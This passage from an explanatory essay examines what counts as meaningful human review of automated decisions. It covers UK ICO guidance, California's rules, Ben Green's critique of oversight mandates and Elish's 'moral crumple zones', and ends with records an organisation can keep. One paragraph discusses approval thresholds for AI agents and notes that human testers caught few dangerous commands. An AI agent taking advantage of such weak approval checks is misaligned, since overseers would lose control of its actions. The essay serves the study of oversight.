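- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, which is awkward for some of the designs that work best in experiments.

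| Design | Meaningful involvement under the draft guidance? |
|---|---|
| An official examines every case and can change the result | Yes |
| The model decides 800 confident cases and an official examines 200 uncertain ones | For the 200, but not for the 800 |
| An official checks a random sample of cases | Not for cases outside the sample |
| The decision takes effect and an official reviews it the next day | No |
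| An official types in the data and the system decides | No |

Selective review may still be the best design, but if the 800 decisions are significant, the organisation has to treat them as solely automated. It must give people information about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Approving a benefit counts as a significant decision, just as refusing one does, so the rules still apply to approvals even if an official reviews only the refusals.

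The new permission is also narrower for sensitive data, including health information. An organisation can base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides grounds and there is also a substantial public interest. DWP's condition codes describe people's illnesses, so the department would face this stricter test if officials stopped taking a real part in benefit decisions based on those codes.

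### What the regulator found in recruitment

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice when employers used recruitment software. Most employers the ICO examined thought the software only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and chose who would go through.

In one case, software rated applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score and could read every applicant's answers. But the manager concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treated the rejections of red applicants as solely automated.

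Human involvement can be real for one applicant and missing for the next, even with the same manager and software. Suppose the manager studies 50 green applications carefully and rejects 400 red ones at a glance. A review of the successful applications would find careful notes but miss the lack of any real check on the 400 people who most needed one. An auditor should therefore sample the rejected cases separately.

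According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO proposed in 2019 that risk reports identify reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI's outputs and could not show that they had genuinely assessed them. Routine agreement alone does not prove poor review, since a reviewer of a very accurate model should agree with it most of the time.

Britain's detailed rules are unfinished. The draft guidance will inform a code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in November 2026.

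Legal 500 also reports that the ICO expects organisations that use AI agents to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds according to the risk of what it can do with personal data. The ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps may add friction, but suggests that they may be needed to keep people informed. Asking for approval of every action would be a poor way to meet this expectation, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught.

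### California's definition

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement.

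To count as a human reviewer, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This closely resembles the British test. If nobody meets these requirements, the business must tell people about the technology, explain on request how it was used, and generally let them opt out. In some cases it need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

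The California rules don't cover government agencies, such as a state benefits office. According to a policy brief that Spatola cites, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the states developing rules for public bodies, with duties that include human review.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

These laws all assume that a suitable person with enough training, information and authority can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and made two objections.

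The first is that people can't do what the policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and neither explanations nor the power to override it reliably fixes this. The second is that, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency that would have struggled to defend automatic decisions, and the company that sold the algorithm, can both say that an official always has the final word.

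Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Much of the evidence supports his first objection, including the radiologists who corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests a similar problem with discrimination. But his claim is too broad if it means that oversight never works. The judge in Dane County improved on the bail recommendations, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County made up for some of the faulty scores. These exceptions strengthen the case for his remedy, because an agency can't know without testing whether its own reviewers will be among them.

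His remedy has weaknesses too. An agency can write a persuasive justification for a bad system, and few members of the public will read it. Approval before launch also can't show how officials will behave two years later, so the agency would have to keep measuring their behavior.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can understand them and change the result. Being judged by a system that can't listen may offend their dignity even when the decision is right. A human reviewer can also give reasons, which the affected person can challenge, and answer for the decision later.

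The GDPR reflects this view by giving people a right to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, whether or not doing so makes decisions more accurate on average.

This is a good argument for having a person who listens, but not for having an official who approves 400 refusals without reading them. The affected person never meets that official, gets no reasons and has no chance to reply. The argument also doesn't show that a human must check every case in advance. An office could let a well-tested model make routine decisions and use the time saved to give a proper hearing to everyone who disputes one. Every refusal should then come with a reason and a simple way to reach someone, so that people don't have to suspect an error before they can object.

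Dignity and accuracy can also conflict. If reviewers make more mistakes than the model, involving them will cause some people to lose money they were entitled to. That may be acceptable in a few serious cases, but an organisation should know how large those losses would be before deciding to use human review.

### Who gets the blame

Human review can also leave the wrong person answerable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over what happened can absorb the blame, she argues, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

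One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Operators relying on this misleading light made serious mistakes and received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle a confusing emergency. They had little practice at this because automation had done most of their flying.

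Under Elish's argument, operators can still make blameworthy mistakes, but investigators should also ask who designed the display, chose the staffing and decided when the operator would take over.

A benefits official could end up in the same position. If a claimant wrongly loses a payment, the log shows the official's name beside the refusal, but not that a manager set a target of three minutes per claim, that a supplier's update made the model worse, or that a designer hid the claimant's description behind a tab.

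Data-protection law mostly places legal duties on organisations, not individual employees. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO likewise considers organisations responsible when AI agents in online advertising make intermediate decisions, and an organisation's actual role matters more than what a contract calls it. An employer can still discipline an official, and a patient may be able to sue a doctor who accepted a bad recommendation.

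Blame can also shift from the person to the algorithm, as it may have when Kentucky judges followed recommendations of leniency. In both situations, responsibility falls on whoever appears to have made the decision, who may not be the person with the most control.

A fairer arrangement makes each party responsible for what they could change. The official answers for ignoring evidence on the screen, the manager for the caseload, and the supplier for known faults it didn't disclose. Whoever approved the system answers for launching it without testing the review step.

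### What a designer should record

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and Uber lost because it lacked this kind of evidence. A log with only a name, a time and "approved" would not have helped it much. The ICO's draft guidance also tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

For each significant decision, the software can record most of the useful facts without extra work for the official:

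| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The model's output and version | What the official was reviewing |
| The evidence on the screen, and which documents the official opened | Whether the official had anything to check the output against |
| Every version of the answers and the decision | Whether the official changed something before the final result |
| When the official opened the case, decided it, and the decision took effect | Whether there was time to review it, and whether review came first |
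| A short reason for each refusal, whether or not the model proposed it | What the official considered decisive |
| Any objection from the affected person, and the response | Whether someone with authority considered it |

In the claim about fatigue, the record might show that the model suggested chronic renal failure and that the official opened the normal kidney results and changed the code before any refusal letter had gone out. That would be good evidence that the official had reviewed the claim. If the record showed that the official accepted the code after four seconds without opening the results, it would be evidence that they had not.

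No individual record can prove that someone was thinking, so the organisation also needs records about the review step as a whole:

- the catch rate and correct acceptance rate on cases with known answers, with the date and number of cases
- the number of cases per official and the time that a proper check takes
- who can override the model, what training they had and whether anyone has suffered for overriding it in good faith
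- known faults in the model, when officials learned of them and what changed as a result
- the names of the people who approved the model, the screen and the caseload

The last item keeps the official from being the only person whose name appears when something goes wrong.

These records contain personal data about claimants and staff, so the GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Recording every mouse movement would be hard to justify and would tempt managers to rank officials by speed. It is better to limit access to the detailed logs, delete them once the time for challenging a decision has passed, and keep only the overall test results for longer.
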